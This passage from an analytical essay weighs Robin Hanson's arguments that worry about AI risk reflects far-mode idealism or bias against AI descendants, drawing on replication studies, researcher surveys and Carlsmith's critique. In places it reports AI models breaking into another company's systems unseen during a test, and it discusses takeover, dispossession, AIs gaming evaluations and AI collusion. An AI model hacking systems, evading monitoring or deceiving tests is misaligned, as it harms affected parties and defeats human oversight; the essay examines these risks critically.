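Psychologists later published hundreds of mostly small experiments on the theory. In *Call for labs for construal level theory replication project*, Keil (2020) put the median sample size at 48 and warned of possible publication bias, journals' tendency to publish successes and leave out failures. A 2015 literature review found a medium-sized effect of distance on abstraction, but when Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for bias in 2024, the effect was near zero. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already found no credible evidence for the theory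 in the published statistics and predicted that a large replication would find none either.

Calderon and colleagues ran that replication in 78 laboratories, with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. They repeated the 1998 and 2006 experiments and adapted the same method to the other two kinds of distance.

| Distance | Near and distant versions | Original effect | Replication (95% interval) |
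|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Home city or a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | none | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance that a friend will move | none | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

An effect of 0.08 means that the average person in the next-year group thinks more abstractly than about 53% of the tomorrow group, where 50% would mean no difference. The negative result for social distance probably comes from a flaw in the questionnaire, because the abstract and concrete descriptions also differed in how positive they sounded. After correcting for this difference, the effect was 0.006. Each experiment had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call small, so small samples can't explain the weak results.

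Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants were inattentive or were not native speakers of the study's language, that some translations changed the meaning, and that the instructions about distance were confusing or weak. The complaint about weak instructions is unconvincing for social distance, because in a pretest with 300 people the descriptions had a very large effect on how distant the imagined person seemed. For time, which matters most here, the critics reanalysed some of the data and ran a new study, and found an effect in both. The two sides therefore agree that people probably think more abstractly about next year than about tomorrow, but disagree about how much more.

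If distance makes people think only slightly more abstractly, it can't do much to bring out their ideals by that route. Even if each standard deviation of abstraction added a full standard deviation to the weight people give their ideals, moving an event from tomorrow to next year would add only 0.08 standard deviations, on Calderon and colleagues' estimate. The year 2200 might have a larger effect, since the experiment on time went no further than next year and asked about locking a door, which has little to do with morality. Distance might also bring out ideals without making people think more abstractly. But Hanson would need new evidence for either claim, because the experiments that made the theory famous no longer support it.

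### Hanson's argument from far mode

Hanson calls concrete thinking "near mode" and abstract thinking "far mode". According to a summary on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, near mode brings to mind the here and now, concrete detail, and safe, feasible actions. Far mode brings to mind other times and people, hypothetical global events, symbolic concerns, and confident predictions. Within each mode, any one of these thoughts also evokes the others, so thinking about a remote date tends to lead to symbolic concerns and confident predictions.

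His argument about the future has three premises:

- People think about the distant future in far mode.
- Far mode favours ideals, by which he means abstract goals that people state openly and usually with pride.
- Far mode also makes people too confident in simple theories.

He concludes that concern for the distant future shows people's ideals more than their plans.

The first premise depends on the effect that Calderon and colleagues found to be tiny. Hanson supports the second with examples as well as experiments. He writes that people on a fast-sinking ship looked out for themselves, while social ideals did more to determine who survived on a slow-sinking one. But the slow ship also gave passengers time to organise and the crew time to keep order, so the difference may have nothing to do with how abstractly people were thinking.

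In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson illustrates the third premise with marriage. People say yes when asked whether they will have a happy marriage, which is made of weeks that go well. But when asked whether their present relationship will go well next week, they aren't sure, because they now think of everything that could go wrong.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people often make their most effective plans from a distance. Readers who replied to one of Hanson's posts on far mode pointed out that in the moment people overeat, procrastinate and drive home drunk. When they think ahead, the same people arrange automatic pension contributions and hand their car keys to a friend, which expresses an ideal and also works. Another reader observed that we know our basic values fairly well but find the practical details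 of a distant choice hard to predict, so values naturally play a larger part in it. On that account, it is sensible for a donor thinking about 2200 to rely on her values, because she knows little else.

Hanson has a separate reason to doubt that early concern can be practical. In the interview he imagines asking people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have achieved nothing, because useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs. This argument doesn't depend on construal level theory, but it applies only if AI is remote, so it applied better in 2019 than it does now, when researchers have powerful systems to examine.

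### Observations that fit the theory badly

"Far Idealism Puzzles" is mostly a list of six things that Hanson himself finds hard to explain. Two of them are that people help more when they picture one person in need than when they picture a large group, and that they care less about whatever is far away, including later outcomes and people unlike themselves. Both make it harder to explain longtermism by far mode. If distance made people idealistic, trillions of unborn strangers ought to move them more than one sick neighbour does, but most people care much more about the neighbour. Far mode is also supposed to affect everyone, while few people are longtermists, so something else must distinguish those few.

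It is also puzzling that lower-class people were more generous, charitable, trusting and helpful than upper-class people in a set of four studies, since Hanson associates power with far mode. This finding also counts against a bolder claim he makes in Overcoming Bias' *Rich Is Far*, where he cites experiments in which reminders of large sums of money made people think more abstractly. He infers that people think more in far mode as the world grows richer and more powerful, and that this could explain why they have gradually extended moral concern to more distant strangers. Concern for the far future would then be partly a by-product of wealth. But if wealth and power had that effect, the rich should have been more generous than the poor in those four studies.

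Hanson also notes that people make more indulgent choices for others than for themselves, although other people are more distant. He links far mode to creativity, yet schools encourage far mode and make pupils less creative. People also put off a task less when its description is concrete. In one experiment, participants had three weeks to return a questionnaire by e-mail, and those whose questionnaire prompted concrete thinking were less likely to procrastinate. This result is puzzling if far mode favours ideals and finishing what we agreed to do is one of them. But it supports his conclusion, because people who think abstractly about a task seem less likely to do it.

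Hanson's solution, which he admits is inelegant, is that other things besides near and far influence idealism. That is surely true, but it means we can't infer that a concern is idealistic from how distant its object is.

### Two dates for nearly the same achievement

Hanson's example of far mode in AI forecasting is an inconsistency in surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group that has run these surveys since 2016, asks about two milestones. The first, "high-level machine intelligence", is reached when unaided AI can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second, "full automation of labor", is reached when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second milestone should come no later than the first.

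Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, says that researchers in the newest survey, who answered in December 2024, gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and of machines being able to take over every occupation by 2098. Those dates are about 18 and 74 years after the survey. The 56-year gap between them is still large, though smaller than the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, which produced 2047 and 2116.

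Hanson said in 2019 that asking researchers about AI in general puts them in far mode, where they apply a simple theory and neglect messy details. He trusts estimates more from researchers who think about the obstacles in their own field. If he is right, a nearer and more concrete question would produce a later date, as it does here.

The gap may have other explanations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. That would justify a later date, but the definition in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* covers only what machines could do. Respondents may have considered adoption anyway. The survey also put the two questions to different participants, so it didn't show individual researchers contradicting themselves. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether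 respondents really expect humanity to build machines that are better at everything and then leave them largely unused for generations. He suspects they just assumed life would go on as normal. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

Even if Hanson's explanation is correct, the gap supports only his claim that abstract questions produce overconfident theories. It doesn't show that ideals produced the earlier date. Ideals could as easily have produced the later one. The question about occupations gives respondents more reason to think of judges and nurses, and those who find a world without humans in these jobs repugnant may be slow to believe it is possible.

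*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a public survey. It found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. Both questions concern 2030, so distance in time can't explain the difference, although people may well think more concretely about their own jobs. The answers are also consistent with each other, since a machine could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do most of what a plumber does.

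Concrete thinking doesn't reliably correct bad forecasts either. In the 2019 interview, Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because experienced researchers saw so many unsolved problems in their own fields. Forecasters have mostly shortened their timelines since, and Todd's comparison of recent forecasts with results found that they had still underestimated progress. A researcher who counts every obstacle may miss a general method that removes many of them at once. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests using the surveys more cautiously, by pooling the answers to both questions and reporting a range. Its pooled estimate gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range is too wide to be of much use for planning, but it reflects what the researchers believe more fairly than either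 median does.

### Why far mode can't explain the choice of AI

Far mode, the abstract way people think about distant events, should make them idealistic about any distant subject. A permanent dictatorship, a long decline in births and the slow loss of our values are all at least as distant as an AI catastrophe, and each conflicts with some widely held ideal. Far mode could therefore explain why someone talks about the future in a lofty way, but not why they choose to talk about AI rather than one of these other risks.

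A preference for simple theories does not seem to explain why AI is a more popular worry than low birth rates. Hanson thinks that many people, especially academics, imagine intelligence as a single powerful thing with a simple essence, although biology and industry suggest that it is a large collection of specialised tools. If far mode favours simple theories, AI could have an advantage over messier dangers, because the theory of a machine that suddenly becomes superintelligent is simple. But the theory that a population shrinks when each generation has too few children to replace itself is even simpler, so the same preference should have made low birth rates at least as popular a worry.

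### Whether the concern survives when it becomes costly

If concern about a distant danger is purely expressive, it should involve little sacrifice and fade as the danger approaches. People can declare themselves against a danger fifty years away without giving anything up. When it is five years away, others start to ask what they will give up, and if Hanson is right, practical details begin to displace ideals.

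AI allows a rough test of whether concern depends on distance, because the expected date has moved closer. In 2016, AI Impacts' respondents expected high-level machine intelligence in 2061, 45 years away. By late 2024 they expected it in 18 years. If their concern depended on distance, it should have weakened. But Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. Support for "much slower" development rose from 5% to 9%. This is only modest evidence against the expressive reading, because ticking a box commits respondents to nothing and only about 10% of the invited researchers replied.

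Conduct is better evidence of people's priorities than the ideals they state. A September 2026 Bloomberg article, reprinted by the Greek site Insider.gr, describes how concern grew after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the researchers running the test knowing. A researcher at Anthropic resigned, saying that the leading companies were gambling with people's lives. A colleague who still leads one of Anthropic's safety teams said publicly that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he was open to slowing the company's work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for slower development and independent evaluation of models. OpenAI had released its newest model, Astra, only the week before the resignation.

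These acts involved very different sacrifices. The researcher who resigned gave up a job, while Altman gave up nothing by saying he was open to slowing down. Amodei's call is harder to judge. If every company slowed together, Anthropic would lose revenue but keep its position, so asking for a general slowdown is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping training a model while rivals carry on. By the same reasoning, a promise to pause means little until a company has a strong commercial reason to break it. The release of Astra suggests that OpenAI's concern had not yet outweighed its reasons to compete.

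People sometimes make sacrifices to show who they are, so a large sacrifice doesn't prove that a concern is practical. A monk's fast, for example, is a hardship that also expresses his faith. To understand the researcher's resignation, we would want to know whether he expected it to change what the companies did, and whether he would have stayed if he had thought he could do more good from inside.

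Companies also have motives unrelated to ideals. A firm whose models break into another firm's computers may face lawsuits, new regulation, a damaged reputation and the loss of customers. Fear of these consequences could make it slow down even if nobody there cared about the distant future. Such a slowdown would count against the view that talk of AI risk is merely expressive, since the company would be acting to prevent a harm, but it would not show concern for distant generations, because the company might only be trying to avoid a lawsuit in the near future.

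A company's actions in 2026 also can't show why people worried about AI in 2016, when researchers thought advanced AI was 45 years away. Their concern may have been expressive then and become practical as the danger approached. The sacrifices they made at the time would be better evidence of their motives, because no company's models were breaking into other firms' computers yet, and a donor who paid for safety research had little to gain from it.

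## Whether fear of AI is fear of descendants with different values

Hanson also thinks that much of the fear of AI is an old fear of descendants who won't share our values, which people direct at machines because machines are outsiders. This explanation applies however near the danger is.

His argument, which he made in 2023, starts from three claims about humans:

- Human cultures are very plastic, so people raised in different ones can hold very different values.
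- Over the past 100,000 years cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
- That pace will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours even if nobody builds an advanced AI. Researchers call an AI "aligned" if it wants what its makers would want it to want. Hanson argues that, by that standard, our human descendants won't be aligned with us either. A person who fears unaligned AIs but not unaligned human descendants is therefore just favouring humans over AIs.

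The figure of fifty matches a forecast by Hanson, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and he expects that it may double every few months within a few centuries. At fifty times today's pace, it would double every 3.6 months. If values also changed fifty times faster, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years at today's rate, and someone aged thirty at the start of the acceleration would see 2,500 years' worth by the age of eighty.

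At today's growth rate, the economy would double about 67 times in a thousand years and become roughly 10^20 times as large, which is far more growth than has occurred since the year 1000. This is a reason to doubt that values can keep changing in step with the economy for that long, since people can go on loving their children and hating pain while output keeps doubling.

The forecast also weakens the claim that all this would happen without AI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson writes that living people might see thousands of years' worth of change in their lifetimes, but he attributes this to an economy dominated by AI. Without AI, human values might still drift as far, but it would probably take centuries. Someone who wants to live out her life among people she understands would care a great deal about that delay, even though it makes little difference to a longtermist.

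### Whether AIs are our descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson goes further and calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for her behaviour and that of her descendants, and claims that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been in culture, not DNA. He argues that we are now giving AIs our tendencies to value laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty, and that these AIs will tend to pass them on to the AIs they help to build. He calls an instinct to fight one's own descendants a huge evolutionary mistake.

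He compares opponents of AI to someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth in case settlers in space one day outnumber and kill those who stayed. He thinks evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind of descendant before any settlers exist, though it might make sense to take sides once both groups do.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) objects that Hanson's argument misses the basic distinction between biological and cultural descent, which does matter here. If a woman's children all die but her songs survive in a machine, she has descendants by Hanson's definition, even though she has lost her children. What natural selection favours also doesn't settle what she ought to want. And she can object to the creation of a dangerous rival before it exists, just as a couple can decide not to buy a tiger without being prejudiced against tigers.

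### Carlsmith's reconstruction

In January 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, reconstructed Hanson's accusation in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans. They think AIs are likelier to murder everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and likelier to have values that would make the future worth almost nothing.
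2. Neither belief is true.
3. The greater fear of AIs is therefore an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

Most of the dispute is about the second step. But even if Hanson is right about it, the third doesn't quite follow. A person may fear AIs more simply because she has misread the evidence, which is an error but not a prejudice. To show partiality, Hanson would also need to show, for example, that the person accepts weaker evidence against AIs than against people.

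Carlsmith also thinks that some of Hanson's accusations are mistaken. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doesn't care whether a mind is made of silicon, and he and those who agree with him are generally happy to care about the welfare of conscious AIs. It is also sometimes reasonable to fear someone for being different. Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob who, unlike you, likes to murder. You would be right to be afraid if Bob gained power. Every ethical view has to point to differences to explain why we may eat apples but not babies, and own laptops but not slaves. The question is whether AIs differ from future humans in a way that makes them more dangerous.

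### Whether AIs are likelier to kill or dispossess people

Hanson gives two reasons to think they are not. He expects companies to design AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because AIs have to fit into jobs and institutions built for humans. He also doubts that kindness is the main thing stopping humans from robbing and killing each other. Most working adults could try to kill all the retirees and take their property. In his view they don't because they fear punishment and social disapproval, and because succeeding once would make it easier for someone else to do the same to them. He expects AIs to face the same deterrents.

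Carlsmith replies that Hanson takes too much for granted here, because laws that protect humans may stop working once AIs have most of the hard power. Hanson's own example of robbing retirees suggests why, since workers expect to retire one day and so have a personal interest in a rule against it, whereas an AI does not expect to become human. An AI may expect a more capable AI to overtake it, and so want a rule against robbing the weak, but AIs could agree on a rule that protects outdated AIs and leaves humans out.

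People could also lose everything without any violence. In Quillette, Hanson divides the future economy into AIs, people who own AIs or the things AIs need (such as hardware, energy and land), and everyone else, which includes almost everyone alive today. If AI took over the economy quickly, he writes, people in this last group would lose most of their wealth and their ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. He proposes insurance that would pay out from a worldwide portfolio of AI-related assets if AI suddenly took most jobs. Future humans pose much less of this threat, because a child takes about twenty years to grow up and compete for jobs, while a company can copy an AI at once.

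Hanson's argument also relied on monitoring. He wrote in 2023 that the institutions supplying AIs usually test them in great detail, because they are liable for the damage the AIs cause. Three years later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in shows that close monitoring can miss serious misconduct, though not that AIs want to kill anyone.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought it had overlooked an important part of Hanson's case, which is that AIs may not act as one group. Clever people could in principle band together and defeat everyone else, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as a side. AIs might be similarly divided. An AI planning a violent takeover would have to tell others, any of which might expose the plan, and an AI trained to catch deception would have no reason to protect a deceiver just because both were AIs.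 In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett likewise thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise, and expects unaligned AIs to integrate into society.

This is a good objection to stories in which every AI joins the same plot, but it is less reassuring about the outcome for humans. Another reader replied that unless many of the AIs are reliably aligned, the results might look the same to us whether or not the AIs unite. European empires, for example, fought each other for centuries and still took most of the land in the Americas from the people who lived there.

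Finally, killing everyone differs from an ordinary change in values between generations, in which the old stay alive while the young come to run things differently. If AIs killed all humans, eight billion people would die against their will, which would be a catastrophe even if the AIs shared all our values. Hanson answers that rapid change among humans carries a similar danger. Older people might hope to retire to the margins and live off their investments, but he thinks nothing guarantees that their powerful and very different descendants would let them. This is possible, but he would need evidence for it, since past changes in values, though large, have seldom led the young to kill the old.

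### Whether AIs would make the future worth less

The other belief Hanson disputes is about the value of what comes afterwards. He returned to it when Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) summarises their argument as follows. Natural selection gave humans a taste for ice cream and for sex with contraception, which would have been very hard to predict from what selection rewarded. In the same way, we can't predict from an AI's training what it will want once it is far more powerful. Most things it could want would lead it to kill us, and because joy is rare among possible minds, it probably wouldn't enjoy the universe afterwards.

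Hanson objects that the same reasoning would also show that human descendants will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker, since they too will change through something like training or selection. Some people replied that AIs may change faster. He answered that human values will also change quickly, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter rather than how much the creatures involved experience. Others said that human desires are less pliable than an AI's, and he answered that culture makes humans quite pliable.

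His reply about speed works better for the far future than for the present. If values end up the same either way, it may not matter in the year 3000 whether the change took ten years or five hundred. But the faster values change, the more likely people alive today are to live long enough to be harmed by the results.

The disagreement about pliability is more important, because it concerns what would stop human values from drifting without limit. A commenter on the post *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that children mostly turn out well because the brain's structure and growth restrict what they can learn. An AI has no such brain, the commenter argues, so a company could raise one as lovingly as a child and get a different result. On this view, every human culture is a variation on one animal's needs, and music, sunshine and a child's laughter will still please people in a thousand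 years. Hanson believes culture now matters much more than DNA. If he is right, biology is a weak protection against drift and his comparison between AIs and future humans is fairly good, but the comparison is not good if biology sets tight limits.

Readers of Hanson's 2025 essay also disagreed about how predictable the results of training are. Falk Lieder argued that a taste for ice cream was predictable, because animals evolve rough detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food, and a new product can trigger a detector without being useful. Developers might therefore foresee similar failures in AIs and prevent them. Erich Grunewald replied that nobody could have predicted poetry, chess, monasticism or philosophy this way. He allowed that one might still conclude from Lieder's reasoning that such failures are very likely, without being able to predict many of the specific ones. But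 he wasn't sure this would help developers much in practice.

Another reader quoted the writer Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders decide which ones reproduce and select against aggression. Companies similarly decide which AIs to develop and release, and customers want helpful ones. But developers mostly see how an AI behaves in tests, whereas breeders live with their dogs, and an AI that understood the tests could pass them regardless of its values. In a related criticism, Carlsmith argues that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that companies will train AIs for the human economy to the claim that AIs will have values like ours. An AI could do its job well without sharing our values, just as an accountant can do excellent work for a firm whose aims she despises.

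### Why drift may call for more control

Hanson can make AIs and future humans look equally worrying in two ways, with opposite consequences for priorities. Suppose a donor scores a future she would fully endorse at 1 and an empty one at 0. She expects a human future to score 0.9 and a future run by unaligned AIs to score 0.1, so preventing an AI takeover saves 0.8. These invented numbers illustrate what depends on each claim.

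If Hanson persuades her that AIs will inherit most of what she values, she might raise the AI future to 0.85. Preventing a takeover would then save only 0.05, apart from the lives of people now living, and she would have little reason to worry about either future. If he persuades her that human values will drift until she would hardly recognise them, she might lower the human future to 0.15. Preventing a takeover would again save only 0.05, but keeping human values from drifting that far would save 0.75, so she should move her money to that.

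Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that he didn't think AI would destroy much more of the future's value than other scenarios would. His statement is consistent with both versions of the example, including the one that isn't comforting.

Carlsmith considers a case in which, without AI, human values would drift until our descendants built a world that was worthless from our point of view. He argues that this would give anyone who cares whether the future is good a reason to control it more, not a reason to stop worrying about AI. He adds that this needn't mean fixing today's opinions forever, since we could leave room for changes we would endorse after reflection.

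Carlsmith also doesn't accept that influencing who comes to exist amounts to brainwashing them. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If you divert the boulder to a button that creates Bill, who cares about moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. Carlsmith concedes that training an AI today is less like choosing between buttons and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. He also remains uneasy about controlling future humans' values, and thinks people who work on AI alignment should share his unease.

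### The ancient Greek test

A natural defense of Hanson is that most of us are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control our values, since they might have preserved slavery. It therefore seems hypocritical to control our descendants' values.

Carlsmith thinks we should ask whether the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be glad that they didn't make our values more Greek. He thinks asking whether we are glad is the wrong question, because almost any creature will be glad that nobody gave it different values. If we accidentally filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values.

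| How values changed | Are the successors glad nobody interfered? | Would their ancestors be glad, on reflection? |
|---|---|---|
| Good arguments turned people against slavery | Yes | Yes |
| Values drifted until the ancestors would find them horrifying even on reflection | Yes | No |
| An accident created beings who want to maximise suffering | Yes | No |

The answers differ because the successors judge the change by values that it produced, so their approval is almost no evidence of whether it was good. The ancestors judge it by the values they had when they made the choice, corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning. On an optimistic view, we could convince Aristotle that slavery is wrong by explaining why, so he would have been mistaken by his own standards if he had prevented its abolition.

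Hanson can't easily use this optimistic story, because he thinks values changed through competition, chance, and economic and technological change, with reason playing little part. If the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, their failure to control us is a poor model for anyone who wants a future they could endorse. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be.

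The better question is what Aristotle would conclude after full reflection. It identifies whose judgement to consult, but nobody knows what he would conclude, and the answer might depend on who argued with him and in what order.

### Hanson's later worry about cultural drift

Since 2023 Hanson has become much more worried about how human values change. He uses "cultural drift" to mean changes in norms and values under too little evolutionary pressure to keep them in check, so a society can adopt habits that make it decline. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he complains that youth movements have been changing key values with little regard for whether the new ones are adaptive.

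Hanson's *The End of Culture* proposes that people steer cultural change deliberately instead of leaving it to accident. They would need to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by studying companies first. They would also need to create governments that better achieve the goals they are given and, hardest of all in his view, come to value adaptiveness more. Because few people care about the adaptive success of their group, he suggests concrete goals that a collapse of civilisation would delay, such as having a million people live in space. He also thinks cultural drift might end soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy, because capitalism already governs most of the AI world.

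In 2023 he urged people to let their artificial descendants choose what to become. That is compatible with a plan to steer human culture, despite the apparent reversal, if he objects only to preserving the content of today's values and wants to preserve the ability to survive and grow. But choosing to preserve that ability is also a value judgement. Weeds survive and grow well too, and Carlsmith asks whether a varied ecosystem of office supplies would be much better than a universe of paperclips.

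Hanson explained more fully what he wants from the future in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview recorded ten years after his book *The Age of Em*. He cares little whether future beings share his cultural values. He wants the future to contain many more beings who find their lives about as happy or meaningful as most humans have, and a civilisation that grows in ability, wisdom and extent. He would therefore count a future of AIs as a success if they were contented and a failure if they were unconscious. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is partly factual, since he expects joy to be common among AIs and they expect it to be rare.

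### What present people may protect

People alive today have the clearest claim to protect their own lives and livelihoods. They can object to being killed or left to starve without a theory about whose values are better, and the objection is the same whether the threat comes from AIs or from human descendants. But this claim covers only the next century or so.

Their claim to protect specific values is weaker, because every earlier generation could have made it, including those that kept slaves. Parents may still teach their children what they love. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes Hanson writing that his culture's food, songs and festivals bring tears to his eyes, even though he can no longer stay loyal to its norms. Teaching leaves the next generation free to disagree, but a permanent world government enforcing today's values, or an AI built to enforce them, would not.

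A third possibility is to protect the conditions that let people discover their mistakes, such as open argument and the ability to reverse decisions. One commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, the one who takes value drift most seriously, wants to learn to judge which changes are desirable before allowing much change. He thinks this is worth taking more than ten of the next billion years to do. Hanson fears that such caution would never end, and that a civilisation afraid of drift would not settle other stars even in a billion years. Enforcing a ban on change would also require a powerful authority, which could itself prevent people from correcting their mistakes.

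An AI takeover could end this kind of moral progress, but so could a permanent dictatorship or a drift in values that left people uninterested in debating values. A donor who wants to protect moral progress therefore has reason to work on all three, and her choice among them depends on how likely each is and how much her money can change.

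## Whether people's values predict which risks they worry about

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear according to the kind of society they want to live in. They reasoned that people can't attend to every danger, so they focus on the ones that help them defend their way of life and blame people who threaten it. Their main example was the American conflict over air pollution and nuclear power, which they explained as a struggle between rival ways of life.

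If the theory is right and extends to the far future, we could predict whether someone fears AI, a permanent dictatorship or falling birth rates from the sort of society she prefers, without knowing what evidence she has seen.

### Grid, group and the four outlooks

Douglas classified ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much control the collective has over its members. "Grid" is how far rank and fixed roles determine what a person may do. An army is high on both, while a commune without leaders is high on group and low on grid. Traders in an open market are low on both. A badly paid worker who must follow other people's rules and has no union or community to support him is low on group and high on grid.

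| Outlook | Group | Grid | Dangers it is expected to stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | High | High | Crime, disorder, foreign attack |
| Egalitarian | High | Low | Environmental disaster, technologies that enrich a few |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Market breakdown, government interference |
| Fatalist | Low | High | None in particular, since harm seems a matter of luck |

The cultural theory of risk is hard to test on far-future risks because the same values can explain different fears. The theory might predict that egalitarians will fear AI because rich companies build it, that individualists will fear a world government, and that hierarchists will fear the loss of inherited values. But an egalitarian could just as easily fear a permanent dictatorship, and an individualist could fear AI because it would help governments watch everyone.

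The anthropologist Åsa Boholm and the psychologist Sander van der Linden have both called the theory circular. Surveys can easily have this problem. If researchers classify a woman as egalitarian partly because she distrusts big companies, finding that she also fears their pollution doesn't explain much.

### How much these outlooks explain

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the theory into what he calls cultural cognition, the idea that people fit their beliefs about facts to the values of the groups they belong to. He places people on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. For a 2012 article in *Nature Climate Change*, Kahan and colleagues asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. Hierarchical individualists gave it about 3 on average, and egalitarian communitarians a little over 7. The two groups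 were furthest apart among people who scored highest on science and numeracy, so ignorance can't explain the gap.

An experiment published in 2011 by Kahan and two colleagues suggests how values might influence which risks people worry about. They showed participants a fictional scientist with excellent credentials and varied his position on issues such as climate change and nuclear waste. Participants were much more likely to accept him as an expert when he took the side that people with their values usually take. So two people who both defer to experts can still reach opposite conclusions about a risk.

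The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected in the 1990s that questionnaires based on cultural theory explain very little of the variation in how risky people think things are. He put it at roughly 5% to 10%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 to 0.32. Suppose we knew only whether someone's outlook was more egalitarian than average, and had to guess whether they worried about a hazard more than the average person. If both scores followed bell curves, we would be right about 57% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

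Kahan's and Sjöberg's results are compatible. Kahan compared people at opposite ends of his scales, on one of the most politically divided issues in the United States. Sjöberg's figure covers all respondents, including the many in the middle, and a wide range of hazards, most of which no party has adopted as a cause. Values probably predict worry about AI only weakly so far, but they could predict it much better if political parties took opposite sides on it.

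There is little evidence on AI itself. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study of public discussion of ChatGPT, cites a 2023 finding by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues that more individualist people have more positive attitudes to AI. This fits cultural theory, which predicts that individualists will resist claims that a new technology is dangerous. But people's general attitude to AI is a poor predictor of whether they fear extinction from it, since someone can enjoy using a chatbot and still expect a later system to cause human extinction.

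Douglas and Wildavsky's theory also implies that a person's worries about different hazards should be correlated, because they all reflect one outlook. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) relies on this idea in using Pew Research Center survey data to compare Americans' views of AI risks with their views of driving safety in their own communities. Even a strong correlation would only weakly support the theory, because people who worry easily would worry about both, whatever kind of society they prefer.

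Comparing countries has also produced little evidence that values predict which risks people worry about. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, expected Chinese participants to think extinction less likely than Americans do, partly because collectivist societies may worry less about technological risks. But the median Chinese estimate for roughly the next hundred years was 15%, compared with 5% for Americans. With only 143 Chinese and 185 American participants, the difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the prediction.

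### Whether most people think extinction is uniquely bad

General outlooks such as egalitarianism are very different from the value judgements that longtermists rely on, such as the judgement that extinction is far worse than a disaster that leaves survivors. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether other people agree with that judgement. They adapted a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

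Most participants ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome, 80% of people dying as worse, and everyone dying as the worst. The researchers then asked them which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. Someone who mainly counts deaths should choose the first, since it involves four times as many deaths. Someone who mainly cares about humanity's future should choose the second, because if 80% died, the survivors could rebuild.

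Each participant saw one randomly chosen version of the question. In one version, zebras replaced the people, and in another, the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. In the "reminder" version, participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences and told that survivors might recover and go on to a long future. In the "good future" version, humanity recovers if necessary and lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

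The table shows the share of participants who thought the step from 80% to 100% was the worse one, counting only those who gave the expected ranking. The samples were 1,251 Britons, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

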